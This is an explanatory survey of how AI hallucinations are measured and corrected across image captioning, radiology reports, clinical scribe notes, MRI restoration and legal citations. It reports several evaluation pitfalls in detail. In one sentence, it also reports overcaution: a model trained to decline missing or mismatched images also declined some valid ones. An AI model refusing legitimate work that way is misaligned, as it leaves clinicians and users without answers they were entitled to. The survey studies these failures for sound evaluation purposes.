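*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares a panel of three language-model judges with thirteen human listeners. The listeners heard recordings and chose the better of two captions for each, for 100 pairs in total. The panel agreed with the majority of listeners on 85.9% of pairs, a kappa of 0.72. Agreement was 93.3% where the scores of the two captions were furthest apart and 73.3% where they were nearly tied, so leaving out the near-ties would have raised the overall figure.

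*Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of questions about satellite and aerial images, tests each of three model judges against the other two, but only on items where those two agree. This method leaves out many of the hardest items and counts a mistake shared by all three judges as agreement. The judges did rank similarly when the researchers compared them with human annotations.

### Correcting a rate for the verifier's mistakes

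OmniHallu flags 81.3% of the unsupported claims in image captions (its recall) and passes 82.7% of the supported ones (its specificity). If 10% of claims are truly unsupported, it correctly flags 8.1% of all claims and wrongly flags another 15.6%, so the measured hallucination rate is about 24%.

| True rate | Measured rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 17.3% |
| 10% | 23.7% |
| 20% | 30.1% |
| 50% | 49.3% |
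| 80% | 68.5% |

The measured rate is too high when hallucinations are rare and too low when they are common. For this verifier, the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is about 48%. The errors also make improvements look smaller than they are. When a model halves its true rate from 20% to 10%, its measured rate falls by only about a fifth.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let t be the true rate, m the measured rate, r the recall and c the specificity. Then:

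m = r × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

m = (1 − c) + (r + c − 1) × t

t = (m + c − 1) / (r + c − 1)

For a measured rate of 23.7%, this gives (0.237 + 0.827 − 1)/(0.813 + 0.827 − 1), or 10%. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth.

### When the correction fails

The formula gives a negative rate if m is below 1 − c. If OmniHallu flagged 15% of a model's claims, the corrected rate would be about −4%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a classifier of similar peer-review comments, sets such results to zero. That is reasonable if the negative value is due to chance, but a negative value may also mean that the verifier's specificity differs on the new material.

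The correction is also imprecise if people have labelled only a few claims. If the verifier judges n new claims, and people have labelled n_s supported and n_u unsupported claims to measure its error rates, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives approximately:

variance of t = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/n_s + t² × r(1 − r)/n_u] / (r + c − 1)²

Suppose people label 100 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones, and a verifier as good as OmniHallu then flags 24% of 2,000 new claims. The corrected rate is about 10%, with a 95% margin of error of 11 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 21%. About nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, which is estimated from the supported claims. Labelling 180 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones would reduce the margin to about 9 points. When researchers can influence which kinds of items people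 label, Lee and colleagues choose the split after a small pilot.

A bigger problem arises when the verifier's error rates differ between the models it evaluates. Suppose two captioning models both have a true hallucination rate of 20%. The verifier's recall is 80% for both, but its specificity is 90% for the first model, which writes plainly, and 80% for the second. The measured rates are 24% and 32%. Correcting both with the average specificity of 85% gives 14% and 26%, which widens the gap from 8 points to 12 even though the true rates are equal.

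*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this effect in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on text questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
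| One correction for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| A separate correction for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

On biology, the raw verdicts and the shared correction both ranked the worse model first, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so its verdicts on Gemma were almost useless. Correcting each model separately avoided a confident error, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. On maths, the judge's J did not clearly differ between the two models, but the shared correction still increased the error.

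PPI++ instead starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample of a model's outputs, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on all outputs and on that sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the result depends mostly on the human labels. Fiedler found PPI++ the most dependable of the methods tested, although it overstated Gemma's lead on biology.

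Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it stays valid when the labelled sample has a different share of errors from the new material. This holds only if the judge's recall and specificity stay the same, the assumption that failed in Fiedler's test. Labelling some outputs from each model is therefore safer when comparing models.

### Wrong labels

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled the 500 photos used in POPE, the benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. Two people agreed on whether each object was visible, absent or ambiguous. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Some of the wrong ones came from labelling a scooter as a motorcycle or parsley as broccoli. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because the object was hard to spot, such as a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

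They corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and retested 17 models. These are four of the results:

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 89.3 (7th) | 89.8 (16th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |

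Most of the errors were "yes" labels that should have been "no", so POPE's scores favoured models that readily answer "yes" and penalised more cautious models for correct answers. The changes in rank look large partly because the top twelve models were within 1.4 points of each other on POPE.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, separately checked a sample of POPE and judged 84% of the items valid. This is close to the result of Neuhaus and Hein's relabelling, which confirmed the official answer for about 85% of questions.

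### Judges that change

Changing the judge model can change the measured hallucination rate even if the outputs stay the same. In tests by Yang and colleagues, UniHD flagged 77.5% of unsupported claims in image captions with GPT-4.1 and 68.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also wrongly flagged 20.1% of supported claims with GPT-4.1 and 18.6% with Gemini. If 40% of the claims in a set of captions were unsupported, the measured rate would be 43% with GPT-4.1 and 38% with Gemini.

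An update to a single provider's model can have the same effect. Fiedler notes that existing guidance recommends running a new judge on the same human-labelled items as the old one. If the new judge's recall or specificity differs from the old one's, the old and new scores are not comparable.

A judge may also favour outputs from its own vendor, given that Koyama and colleagues found self-preference in captioning models. Huang and colleagues chose Claude Opus 5 as their main judge because its vendor made none of the eight image generators they tested. This is a sensible precaution, but they did not measure vendor bias.

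Judges don't always favor models from their own family. Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, rated the older Gemma 3 11.5 points below Qwen on biology, although Gemma 3 was actually ahead. An unrelated judge may also have strong biases, so its verdicts on each model still need checking.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect verifier, a rate measured on a sample of images varies by chance. The 95% margin for a response-level rate p on N outputs is about

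1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

*Focus Matters* (2026) describes 500 images as the standard number for CHAIR. With that many images, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of 3.5 points either way. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 6,100 images.

Two independent results of about 20% would need to differ by roughly 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Testing both models on the same images makes smaller differences detectable, because only the images on which the models differ count, as with the sentences in the AlignDPO test. For example, if only the first model hallucinates on 38 of 500 photos and only the second on another 22, the difference is 3.2 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 3.0.

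Errors cluster within captions, which widens the margin of error for claim-level rates. If 5,000 claims from 500 captions were independent, a rate of 20% would have a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points. With ten claims per caption and a correlation of 0.2 between errors in the same caption, the margin is about 1.9 points. A cluster bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly sampling whole captions with replacement and recalculating the rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers in the same way, and also redraws the classifier's recall and specificity each time.

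A larger sample reduces only this kind of error, not the verifier's.

### Comparing metrics with people and with each other

Yan and colleagues used 20 versions of nine open models to test the benchmarks, including their own, HQH. They ran each benchmark twice, ran it again with reworded prompts, and had people judge a sample of the answers. The table shows how each benchmark's original scores correlate with the results of these three checks.

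| Benchmark | Task | Second run | Reworded prompts | Human judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE | yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER | yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER | captions, scored with CHAIR | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | free answers, graded by GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | free answers, graded by GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
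| HQH | free answers, checked by GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Negating POPE's yes/no questions, which reversed the right answers, lowered Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy from 79% to 50%, because the model answered "no" to almost everything. For captions, even changing the prompt from "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image." greatly changed the length of some models' answers.

POPE's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with human judgement, but people judged answers to the same yes/no questions, so the figure does not show that POPE predicts what a model will invent in a caption. Yan and colleagues designed HQH to do well on these checks, so other researchers need to confirm its results. HQH's main change was to ask GPT-4o whether an answer is right and which extra claims are false, instead of asking for an overall grade.

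*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison for text, covering six kinds of hallucination metric on four data sets and outputs from 37 language models. Most metrics correlated weakly or not at all with each other. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, had a weighted F1 of 0.83 on one set of conversations but 0.49 on another, where guessing would score at least 0.50. GPT-4 was the most consistent judge, with an average of 0.74.

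Two of the metrics were both correct on more than 80% of items in some data sets, but only because they labelled everything as hallucinated and most items were. The metrics also scored refusals differently. Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their scores for similarity to the source but improved their scores from Critic and GPT-4. These results show that metrics with the same purpose can disagree, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not test images or sound, so the results don't show how often multimodal metrics disagree.

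The choice of metric also affects tests of detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* found that ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, often didn't match human judgments of which answers were correct. A language-model judge matched them much more closely. Researchers who use ROUGE to label answers may therefore give a detector a high score for predicting word overlap rather than correctness.

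### Whether reported improvements hold up

Contrastive decoding is a popular way to reduce hallucination without retraining. The model scores each possible next word twice, once normally and once with an input meant to provoke hallucination, such as a noisy version of the photo. Subtracting the second score from a boosted version of the first should suppress invented objects. A separate rule, the plausibility constraint, excludes any word far less likely than the most likely one.

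*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that contrastive decoding methods mostly make a model answer "yes" more often. One of them, VCD, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on a part of POPE where the model had answered "yes" too rarely. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often. Instructing the model to answer "yes" if possible produced similar gains. Questions that POPE wrongly labels "yes" would also favour a model that gives that answer more often.

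*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to captions of 500 COCO photos. The comparison included greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, and ordinary sampling, which picks words at random according to their probabilities. The table gives CHAIR_s, the share of captions with an invented object.

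| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID, another contrastive method | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the plausibility constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the results don't prove that SID is worse than greedy decoding. But neither contrastive method beat greedy decoding on any of the models, which suggests that earlier gains came from comparing these methods with sampling. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of similar size. On LLaVA, the noise gave 51.4%, which matched SID, while VCD gave 57.2%.

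These tests cover a few methods on small models, so other improvements may well be real. A more accurate metric can make a gain look larger, as Wang and Lai found when they removed CHAIR's miscounts from their own method's results.

### What a published score should state

Several of these items come from Fiedler's checklist for model judges:

1. which claims count as unsupported, how the verdicts become one number, and how refusals count;
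2. how many outputs and claims the test covers, how the researchers chose them, and how many disputed items they dropped;
3. the verifier's exact version and instructions, and whether it is related to any tested model;
4. the verifier's recall and specificity for each medium and each model, the number of human labels behind them, and the kappa between annotators;
5. whether the rate is raw or corrected, and by which formula;
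6. a 95% interval, and which sources of error it includes;
7. for a claimed improvement, the result of greedy decoding on the same items, with output length and coverage before and after.

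## Scoring medical reports, notes and scans

A doctor may act on a single sentence in a patient's record, so medical scores often grade errors by the harm they could do. Omissions matter as much as inventions, because leaving out a collapsed lung can be as dangerous as inventing a tumour. Negative statements also need checking, since "no fracture" is a claim about the scan and may be the most important one in the report for a patient who has had a fall.

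### One X-ray report, four scores

Suppose a 75-year-old has a chest X-ray after a fall. The table sets a made-up radiologist's report beside a model's draft.

| Radiologist's report | Model's draft |
| --- | --- |
| Small right pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) | Small left pneumothorax |
| No rib fracture | – |
| Normal heart size | Normal heart size |
| Calcified aorta | – |
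| – | No pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) |
| – | Nodule in the left lung |

The four scores below compare the draft with the radiologist's report, not with the X-ray. If the radiologist saw a nodule but did not mention it, the draft still loses points for reporting it.

Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, introduced RadFact together with a model that writes chest X-ray reports. A language model first splits each report into sentences with one finding each. Another then takes each sentence and decides whether the other report supports it. Checking in both directions gives two figures:

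- precision = draft sentences that the reference supports / all draft sentences
- recall = reference sentences that the draft supports / all reference sentences

Heart size is the only finding supported in either direction, so precision and recall are both 1/4. The pneumothorax on the wrong side lowers both scores. RadFact counts a statement as unsupported if the other report doesn't mention it, so the harmless "No pleural effusion" lowers precision as much as the invented nodule does. Similarly, leaving out "No rib fracture" lowers recall as much as leaving out the calcified aorta, a common finding at age 75.

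The splitting step can also hide errors. The language model is instructed to drop clinical interpretation, and in a test on real reports this removed more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia. A draft's false claim that a shadow suggests pneumonia may therefore be removed before it is checked.

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, used a language model to list the findings on which two reports agree and to count six types of error: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons with an earlier scan that the reference does not make, and missing comparisons. The model labels each error as clinically significant or not, and only significant ones enter the score:

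GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If nothing matches, the score is zero. In the draft, the heart size matches, and the wrong side and the nodule are significant errors, so the score is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. If the model also classifies the missing "No rib fracture" as a significant error, the score is 0.25.

Agreement on easy normal findings can raise this score. If both reports also agreed on three more normal findings, GREEN would rise from 0.33 to 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67, even though the generated report would still put the pneumothorax on the wrong side.

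### Grading by urgency

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, leave normal findings out and weight the abnormal ones by urgency: 1 for urgent, 0.5 for findings that change treatment but can wait, 0.25 for minor ones and 0 for those expected at the patient's age. A calcified aorta has no weight at 75 but could have a weight of 0.5 at 25. If the reference contains findings with any weight and the result is not negative, the score is

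CRIMSON = (credit for matched findings − weight of invented findings) / weight of all reference findings

A matched finding of weight w adds w × w/(w + E) to the score, where E is 0.5 for each significant error in its details, such as the wrong side. If the pneumothorax counts as urgent, its weight is 1, and with one such error it adds 1 × 1/1.5, or 0.67. Subtracting 0.5 for the nodule gives the draft a score of 0.17.

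A report that calls everything normal would score zero here, so the draft scores slightly better than an empty template. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that a finding with a wrong detail still directs the radiologist to the problem. That is reasonable if a radiologist checks every draft against the scan, but without that check, a doctor could treat the wrong lung.

CRIMSON also ignores the missing "No rib fracture", because it excludes all normal findings. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) keeps normal findings and grades them by the question the scan was meant to answer. If a doctor orders a scan to look for a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error, while leaving out a routine normal finding is not an error.

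In RadMatch, a language model extracts the findings from each report, then matches those about the same structure and abnormality, even if they contradict each other. Fixed rules and a language model then grade the differences in ten respects, including side, size and certainty. The main score is the number of significant errors. The draft has three: the wrong side, the missing "No rib fracture" and the nodule. RadMatch counts the wrong side once, whereas RadFact counts it in both directions. RadMatch also does not penalise "No pleural effusion", because it treats an unsupported statement as an error only if the statement reports something abnormal.

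### Agreement with radiologists

The usual test is ReXVal, a set of 200 report pairs in which six radiologists counted the errors. Kendall's tau measures how closely a score's ranking of these report pairs matches the radiologists' ranking. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means that two report pairs picked at random have an 80% chance of being in the same order in both rankings. The table gives tau for the total number of errors.

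| Score | Tau |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU, which measures word overlap | 0.35 |
| RadFact, precision and recall combined | 0.59 |
| GREEN | 0.63 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 |
| GREEN's error count, without the formula | 0.79 |
| RadMatch's count of all errors | 0.79 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 |

Corbière and colleagues compare RadMatch's 0.79 with GREEN's 0.63. But GREEN's error count also reaches 0.79, so RadMatch's advantage on this benchmark seems to come from counting errors instead of dividing by the number of matched findings. In a small test of which of two drafts radiologists preferred, GREEN's formula agreed with them 62% of the time and its error count 57% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

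Baharoon and colleagues report that CRIMSON ranked reports correctly in all 30 cases of a test they built with three radiologists, while GREEN did so in 10. Several of the test's ten categories, such as the handling of normal findings and of the patient's age, match CRIMSON's design goals. The result shows that CRIMSON works as designed, but it is weak evidence that CRIMSON is three times as good as GREEN.

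Scores are harder to validate for CT reports, which are longer. Corbière and colleagues had radiologists read 300 CT reports into which a language model had inserted errors. Two radiologists' counts had a tau of 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones, so they disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which were present. RadMatch reached 0.53 for all errors and 0.45 for significant ones. The second figure is above the agreement between radiologists, but it is weak evidence of RadMatch's judgement because the radiologists often disagreed about what counts as significant.

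Asking the same language model how many significant errors a report contained worked about as well as RadMatch's three steps (0.42 on the CT reports). For all errors, asking directly worked better, at 0.66. But RadMatch also produces a list of findings that a radiologist can check. Three radiologists checked the lists for 60 pairs of reports and confirmed 93.6% of the errors, but they agreed that only 75 of the 100 errors RadMatch had called significant were significant.

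Two other studies found similar weaknesses in language-model judges. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that most judges counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more. An imperfect verifier likewise overstates low hallucination rates and understates high ones. The judges also undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) found that judges struggle to tell clinically significant errors from harmless rewording.

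As a baseline for error counts, Corbière and colleagues scored a fixed report that calls everything normal, whatever the scan shows. Several chest X-ray models made fewer significant errors than this template, but in 38 of 41 tests of CT models, the model did significantly worse. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of the studies in one data set, and in 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate. Some claims counted as unsupported may be true findings that the radiologists left out of their reports. But in two of the four CT data sets, even the best-placed model would match the template only if at least 43% of its unsupported claims were acceptable.

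### Comparisons with an earlier scan

Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one and write, for example, "effusion unchanged". If a model receives only the new scan, nothing in its input supports that claim. Bannur and colleagues trained one version of their model without earlier scans or the notes about them. It still made comparisons in close to 75% of its reports, about the usual rate in that data set. A version trained with earlier scans made far fewer comparisons when those scans were missing.

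The same problem occurred with side views. A model trained without side views mentioned them at close to the usual rate of 36%. After training with them, the rate fell to 5% in cases that had no side view.

A score based on a reference report can miss these errors. Suppose the radiologist had the earlier scan and wrote "effusion unchanged", and the model guessed the same words. All four scores would count the claim as correct because the reference supports it. GREEN has an error type for invented comparisons, but it covers only comparisons missing from the reference. Lucky guesses are likely to be common in a data set where most reports contain comparisons.

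A better test compares the report with the input the model received. Bannur and colleagues withheld the earlier scans and used a language model to count the generated reports that still mentioned a change. The share of such reports should be close to zero, even when the radiologist's report mentions a change, because the model had no earlier scan to compare.

### Images the model never received

The same test can also withhold the current image. Asadi and colleagues, who call invented descriptions of missing images "mirages", asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without attaching any, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer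 diagnosis.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, also tested how models respond to the wrong image. They paired each of 1,000 questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, tissue slides and ordinary documents, in turn with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. A judge model received a caption of the image the tested model had seen. An answer given with a wrong or black image counted as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described what the wrong image showed.

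Their explanation is that ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring images. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, then

lowest loss without using the image − lowest loss using it = I(A; V | Q)

Loss is the error that training is meant to reduce, and the right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If most answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions, the image adds little. Training data also rarely contain missing or mismatched images, so the model does not learn to decline to answer.

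Before extra training, the models produced mirages for 45–88% of the black and wrong images. Training them to decline such images lowered this to 3–18%. It eliminated mirages for black images, and most of those that remained involved wrong images from the same field. In a hospital, that could mean another patient's chest X-ray, the mistake staff would find hardest to notice. Human annotators also struggled with these cases, with two of them disagreeing on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for black images.

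The drawback of this improvement was that one model also declined valid images, with the share ranging from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs.

### Notes from recorded visits

An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts the doctor's note. Errors can enter during transcription, since speech recognisers such as Whisper sometimes invent phrases, or during drafting. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied the drafting step in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of primary care consultations in 18 experiments with 25 notes each. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

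| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The last row is calculated from the others. A note contains, on average, more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. This is because omissions are much more common, even though a hallucination is more likely to be major, as Asgari and colleagues emphasise. The 1.47% hallucination rate can also mislead, because it is a share of sentences and a note averages 29 sentences. If no note had more than one hallucinated sentence, 42% of the notes would contain one.

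About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. These are especially hard to catch because a colleague who reads "no chest pain" without access to the recording has no reason to doubt it. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients.

The overall rates combine results from good and bad prompts, so they don't describe any single system. One experiment, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best prompts led to one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and another led to two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

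Twenty-five notes are too few to support Asgari and colleagues' statement that their best error rates were lower than those in an earlier study of human-written notes. Even with no major omissions in 25 notes, the true share of notes with one could be as high as 11%. They also revised their prompts in response to errors and compared versions on the same consultations, so new consultations would probably produce more errors. They worked at Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from the company's product.

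For major errors, the researchers then graded the possible harm on a scale inspired by medical device certification. The grade depends on how bad the injury could be and how many patients it could affect:

| Possible harm | One patient | Several patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury without quick recovery | major | catastrophic |
| Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | considerable | major |
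| Minor injury without quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | significant | considerable |
| Minor injury with quick recovery, slight upset or inconvenience | minor | significant |

"Major" means different things for errors and for harm. A hallucination that changes a patient's treatment is a major error, but its harm is minor if the likely result is a brief minor injury.

Evidence from clinics is harder to interpret. In the pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They checked 356 of the notes for hallucinations, omissions, accidental inclusions and bias, and rated the possible harm of each error from 0 to 5. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians also audited their own notes and reported that hallucinations and omissions were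 infrequent. Without a recording, clinicians must audit from memory, so a detail that both they and the scribe missed will not count as an omission.

Simulated visits avoid this problem because the right answers are known. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe recorded medication histories using both video and sound. It made 46 errors in 2,160 details, or about 2%. Of these, 36 were wrong entries and 10 were omissions. One wrong entry recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, which counts the same in the 2% figure as a mistyped date of birth.

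In a cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, which is an easy error to spot. Another draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described a history of cancer. This error is more dangerous because it looks like something a doctor might write.

Published rates vary too widely to serve as a benchmark for new tools. They range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries. It also reports that only one of 30 studies in a recent review analysed the risk to patients. Omission rates also depend on clinical judgement about what a note can safely leave out, as *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out. The right omission rate is therefore above zero, and two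 careful doctors may set it differently.

### Restored scans

Some models produce scans instead of describing them. Low-field MRI scanners, which are common where resources are limited, give blurry images. A restoration model can sharpen these images, but it may also add a fold of brain tissue that the patient doesn't have.

Kim and colleagues, who developed HalluGen, divide these errors according to whether the blurry scan can reveal them. Let A be the process that turns a sharp image into a blurry one. If x is the true image and x̂ the restored one, then:

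- intrinsic hallucination: A(x̂) ≠ A(x)
- extrinsic hallucination: A(x̂) = A(x), but x̂ differs from x

Intrinsic errors here are claims that the source data contradict, and extrinsic errors are claims that the data can't verify. Suppose a scanner records only the average of each pair of pixels, so it records 4 when the true values are 3 and 5. A restored pair of 7 and 5 is an intrinsic error because it averages 6. A restored pair of 5 and 3 is also wrong, but it averages 4, so the error is extrinsic and can't be detected from the scan.

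Standard measures of picture quality can miss both kinds. In examples with brain scans and industrial photos, Kim and colleagues found that three common measures (PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS) rated images with invented structures above correct but slightly blurred ones. The formula for PSNR shows how this can happen. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / average squared error)

and higher is better. Take an image of 256 by 256 pixels with an invented patch of 20 by 20. If every pixel in the patch is off by 0.3 and the rest are perfect, PSNR is 32.6. If blur puts every pixel in the image off by just 0.03, PSNR is 30.5. The invented patch covers only 0.6% of the image, so averaging nearly hides it.

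A better measure needs examples with the invented regions marked, but experts agreed poorly on where those regions were (kappa 0.30). HalluGen instead creates hallucinations in known places. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Normally, each step also makes the image match the blurry scan more closely. To create an intrinsic hallucination, HalluGen reverses that correction inside a chosen patch. To create an extrinsic one, it keeps the correction but pushes the patch away from the true image.

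For each of 1,450 brain scans, the resulting data set has an ordinary restoration, an intrinsic hallucination and an extrinsic one, making 4,350 images in total. Two experts who tried to tell the hallucinations from ordinary restorations were right only 50.5% of the time. Inside the altered patches, the extrinsic hallucinations matched the blurry scan better than the ordinary restorations, with an average squared error of 0.003 compared with 0.006. Checking a restored image against the blurry scan would therefore not expose them.

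Kim and colleagues used the data set to develop SHAFE, a measure that compares the restored and true images patch by patch and gives more weight to suspicious patches, so that small errors aren't lost in the average. Its AUROC for detecting hallucinations was 0.25 higher than that of traditional measures. Part of that gain may come from how the test images were made, because HalluGen creates extrinsic hallucinations partly by changing the features that an image-recognition network extracts, and SHAFE compares such features. SHAFE also needs the true sharp image, which a clinic with only a low-field scanner doesn't have. For such clinics, the researchers trained separate detectors on the artificial errors and tested them on real restorations.

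## Scoring legal text, transcripts and images used as evidence

A legal argument needs support from both the case file and the law. The file holds the facts of the dispute, in contracts, witness statements, photos and recordings. The law consists of statutes and earlier court decisions, which lawyers cite so that a judge can look them up. The argument "The shop knew about the ice, so it must pay the customer" fails if nothing in the file shows that the shop knew, or if no law makes a shop liable for ice it knows about.

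### Three checks for a citation

A citation can fail in three ways, so a scorer needs three checks:

1. Does the case exist?
2. Do the quoted words appear in it?
3. Does it say what the lawyer cites it for?

A program can do most of the first two checks. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool that compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million citations in a public collection and flags those it can't find. A flag doesn't prove that a citation was invented, because the collection may be missing a real decision. A program can do the second check by searching the decision for the quoted words. The third check, according to Hicks, still requires careful reading.

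The same checks work for exhibits. Suppose a customer slips on ice outside a shop, and the customer's lawyer files a brief with five made-up citations:

| Source | Exists | Contains the quotation | Supports the point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A | no | – | – |
| Case B | yes | no | yes |
| Case C | yes | yes | no, the words are an argument that the court rejected |
| Case D | yes | nothing quoted | yes |
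| Exhibit 4, a security video | yes | nothing quoted | no, someone steps around the ice, but the face is out of view |

A scorer who checks only existence finds one failure in five, or 20%. Adding the second check raises this to 40%, and adding the third raises it to 80%.

A citation can also pass all three checks and still be useless because a later court overruled the case. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each decision. Hicks lists another mistake, a concession that hurts the client. No hallucination score would catch that, since a needless concession may contain no unsupported claim.

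### Legal research tools

Many legal research tools search a database for relevant documents and have a language model answer from what they find. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not choose questions the tools were known to get wrong.

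Of these questions, 80 covered general legal research, 70 depended on a particular place or time, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One assumed that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. The table applies their categories to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

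| Category | Answer | Source cited | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and grounded | yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | accurate |
| Misgrounded | yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | hallucinated |
| Ungrounded | yes | none | incomplete |
| Incorrect | no | any or none | hallucinated |
| Refusal | none | – | incomplete |

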